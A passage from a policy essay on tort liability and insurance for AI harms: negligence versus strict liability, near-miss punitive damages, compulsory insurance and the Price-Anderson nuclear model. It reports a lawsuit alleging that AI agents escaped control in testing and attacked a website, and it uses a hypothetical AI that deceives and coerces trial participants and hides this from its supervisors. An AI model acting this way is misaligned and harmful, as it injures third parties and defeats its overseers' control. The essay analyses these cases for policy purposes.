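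The panel was more lenient about misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) says the panel compared developers to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable when a customer stabs someone, despite knowing that some might. A developer would be liable for a criminal's misuse mainly if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the model's uses, the more extreme the case would have to be for its developer to be liable. Developers are therefore most protected when their models are general-purpose, which is also when they know least about how people will use them. If nobody was at fault, the victim usually bears the loss. Strict product liability in Britain mainly covers AI built into physical goods, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this.

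A California case may test the argument that unpredictability is itself foreseeable. In November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models "do not behave predictably" and still tested them without their usual safeguards in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

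This argument is strong against a company whose agents have already escaped several times, because the company can watch them more closely without knowing which website they will attack next. It is weaker when a model does something no model has done before. If the common knowledge that new models are unpredictable were enough to make any harm foreseeable, developers could never use surprise as a defence, and courts would still have to decide what precautions a reasonable company would have taken against a danger nobody had described.

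Bonta is asking for court orders and civil penalties, not compensation for Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. He also argues that the company made deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit could therefore make OpenAI change its testing without settling who would compensate the victims of a future attack.

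### What courts need to know under strict liability

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm other people. Weil thinks it is not, and favours strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he points out that courts would find strict liability easier to apply because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm and put a value on that harm.

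The developer would have to decide how much to spend on looking for dangers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has an unknown flaw that will do $100 million of damage. A new test costs $2 million and would find half of such flaws. If no other company uses the test, a court may not consider a company careless for skipping it, so a company liable only for negligence has little financial reason to pay for it. Under strict liability, the test saves the company an average of $5 million in damages, so the company will run it even if no judge or official has ever heard of it.

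Courts can find a whole industry negligent. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few other tugs had them. But radios already existed, and a court can't easily blame an AI developer for failing to use a test that nobody has invented.

Strict liability therefore makes the company bear the results of its decision, which is one of the conditions for leaving a decision to the person on the spot. It does not give the company foresight. The company in the example had to guess the chance of a flaw, and if it had guessed 1 per cent instead of 10, it would have skipped the test. But liability gives it a reason to guess carefully, and to go slowly when it can't guess at all.

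Defenders of restraint may object that developers will release too little if they pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits directly with grants or prizes. This would be better targeted than excusing developers from paying for accidents, but officials would have to know which benefits to reward.

Congress is considering both strict liability and negligence standards. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is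 closer to negligence. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a court would have to decide which limits are reasonable.

### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay damages beyond its assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, because a disaster would bankrupt it. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million. The developer therefore has no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability and with perfect knowledge of the odds.

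A richer company would buy this safeguard but would face the same problem with a larger disaster. Much of an AI company's value also depends on expected future profits, so that value might vanish after a catastrophe, just when the victims need the money.

Liability also fails to cover some other harms. Weil accepts that it cannot deal with political disinformation, for which the law offers no compensation. It also cannot cover the harm a company does when it publishes a model's weights, which helps its rivals catch up and so pushes everyone to take less care. And a developer may be liable for harm done with stolen weights but still be unable to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

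### Damages for near misses

Weil would deal with the problem of bankruptcy by making companies pay for catastrophes that almost happened. If a model causes modest harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost, to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million.

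American courts would resist this because they usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and worry about due process when the award is many times the actual loss. In Weil's example, it is 200 times. He thinks state courts could change these rules and that legislatures could do it faster.

The jury's estimate is a more serious difficulty. If the chance of catastrophe was 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion, and there is no record of similar cases to show which estimate is right. Weil concedes that this is hard, but replies that every policy for reducing the risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is true, but an official deciding whether to require a test can often use a rough estimate, while a jury has to set an exact sum.

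The award in the example also assumes that every equally dangerous system leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer would pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, which is too little to make it careful enough. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but $20 billion might bankrupt the company, which is the problem Weil was trying to avoid. He acknowledges that the method fails if small warning accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

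Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training a model never to deceive patients when it would still deceive its supervisors. Weil accepted this possibility in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would set the highest damages for small harms that companies can prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely. Juries would then have to understand how those harms are connected to the risk of catastrophe, which researchers often do not understand.

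### How insurers price a risk without a record

Weil would also have legislatures require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release the model. Release would then often depend on an insurer, which would be more cautious than the developer and have its own money at stake, but would need some way to price the risk.

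Insurers normally price a risk from past losses, as the fire insurer does in Knight's example. But a clean record is a poor guide to the price of covering a rare disaster, just as it is to the quality of a private regulator. Suppose frontier models have run for a combined 100 years without causing a $10 billion disaster. The true risk might be close to zero, but a risk of 3 per cent a year would still produce such a record about one time in 20. The fair premium could therefore be almost nothing or $300 million a year.

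AI also makes it harder to pool risks. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim over something their chatbot does. If the chatbots fail independently, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20. If they all use the same model and always fail together because of a shared flaw, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average payout is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve when the chatbots fail together.

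When insurers have no record of past losses, they borrow figures from similar risks, ask experts to imagine what could go wrong, and add a margin to the premium for uncertainty. They can also limit the payout, make the customer pay the first part of any loss, or exclude the risk. Some fund research, as American fire insurers did when they supported the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories and tested electrical equipment for fire hazards.

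*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that exclusions were spreading as losses grew. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. New policies have begun to fill part of the gap. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer can measure a chatbot's accuracy when it sells such a policy and again after a claim, but it can't make similar measurements for a catastrophe that has never happened.

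If insurers refused to cover the most capable models because they had no data, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on those models. If insurers competed for customers by guessing low about the risk, the insurance would provide little protection. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond the limit of its policy.

### The nuclear model

Private insurers faced the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s, and companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the result as strict liability for reactor operators, combined with private and public insurance and a federal backstop. At first, private insurers covered up to $60 million for each reactor and the government promised up to $500 million more.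 If an accident costs more than the operator's own policy covers, all operators now contribute, which gives each a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would save on lawsuits and let insurers use all their money to cover one party. Developers could pay more under a cap than they do now, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. If the developer with $5 billion had to insure itself up to a cap of $20 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, four times its expected loss without insurance.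 A safeguard that halved the risk would save it $100 million a year instead of $25 million, provided the insurer could tell that the safeguard worked.

The developer would still pay for only a fifth of the $1 billion expected harm, and the public would bear the rest, so Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson. He thinks it suits a technology that regulators know how to make safe, where the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. But they cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster with or without a cap, and his alternative depends on near misses and on juries being able to put a dollar value on them.

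A nuclear accident is also easier to define than an "AI incident," and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as one for insurance purposes. Investigators can measure radiation around a damaged reactor, but they may not be able to show that a criminal's virus came from a particular model.

A fund that pays victims regardless of fault would avoid some of these disputes. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) compares such schemes with ordinary lawsuits and with legal immunity for companies that accept audits, which is similar to what Ball proposes for private regulators. A no-fault fund would pay people quickly, even if no developer could have foreseen their injuries. However, if every developer paid the same levy, none would save money by being careful, and a levy based on risk would require the estimates that insurers lack.

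The nuclear example is weak support for relying on liability instead of regulation. Congress combined the cap with detailed safety rules and licences for reactors, and Weil thinks those rules became strict enough to stifle the industry. A government that promised to pay for AI disasters above a cap would become an insurer and would have good reason to inspect the models before taking on the risk.
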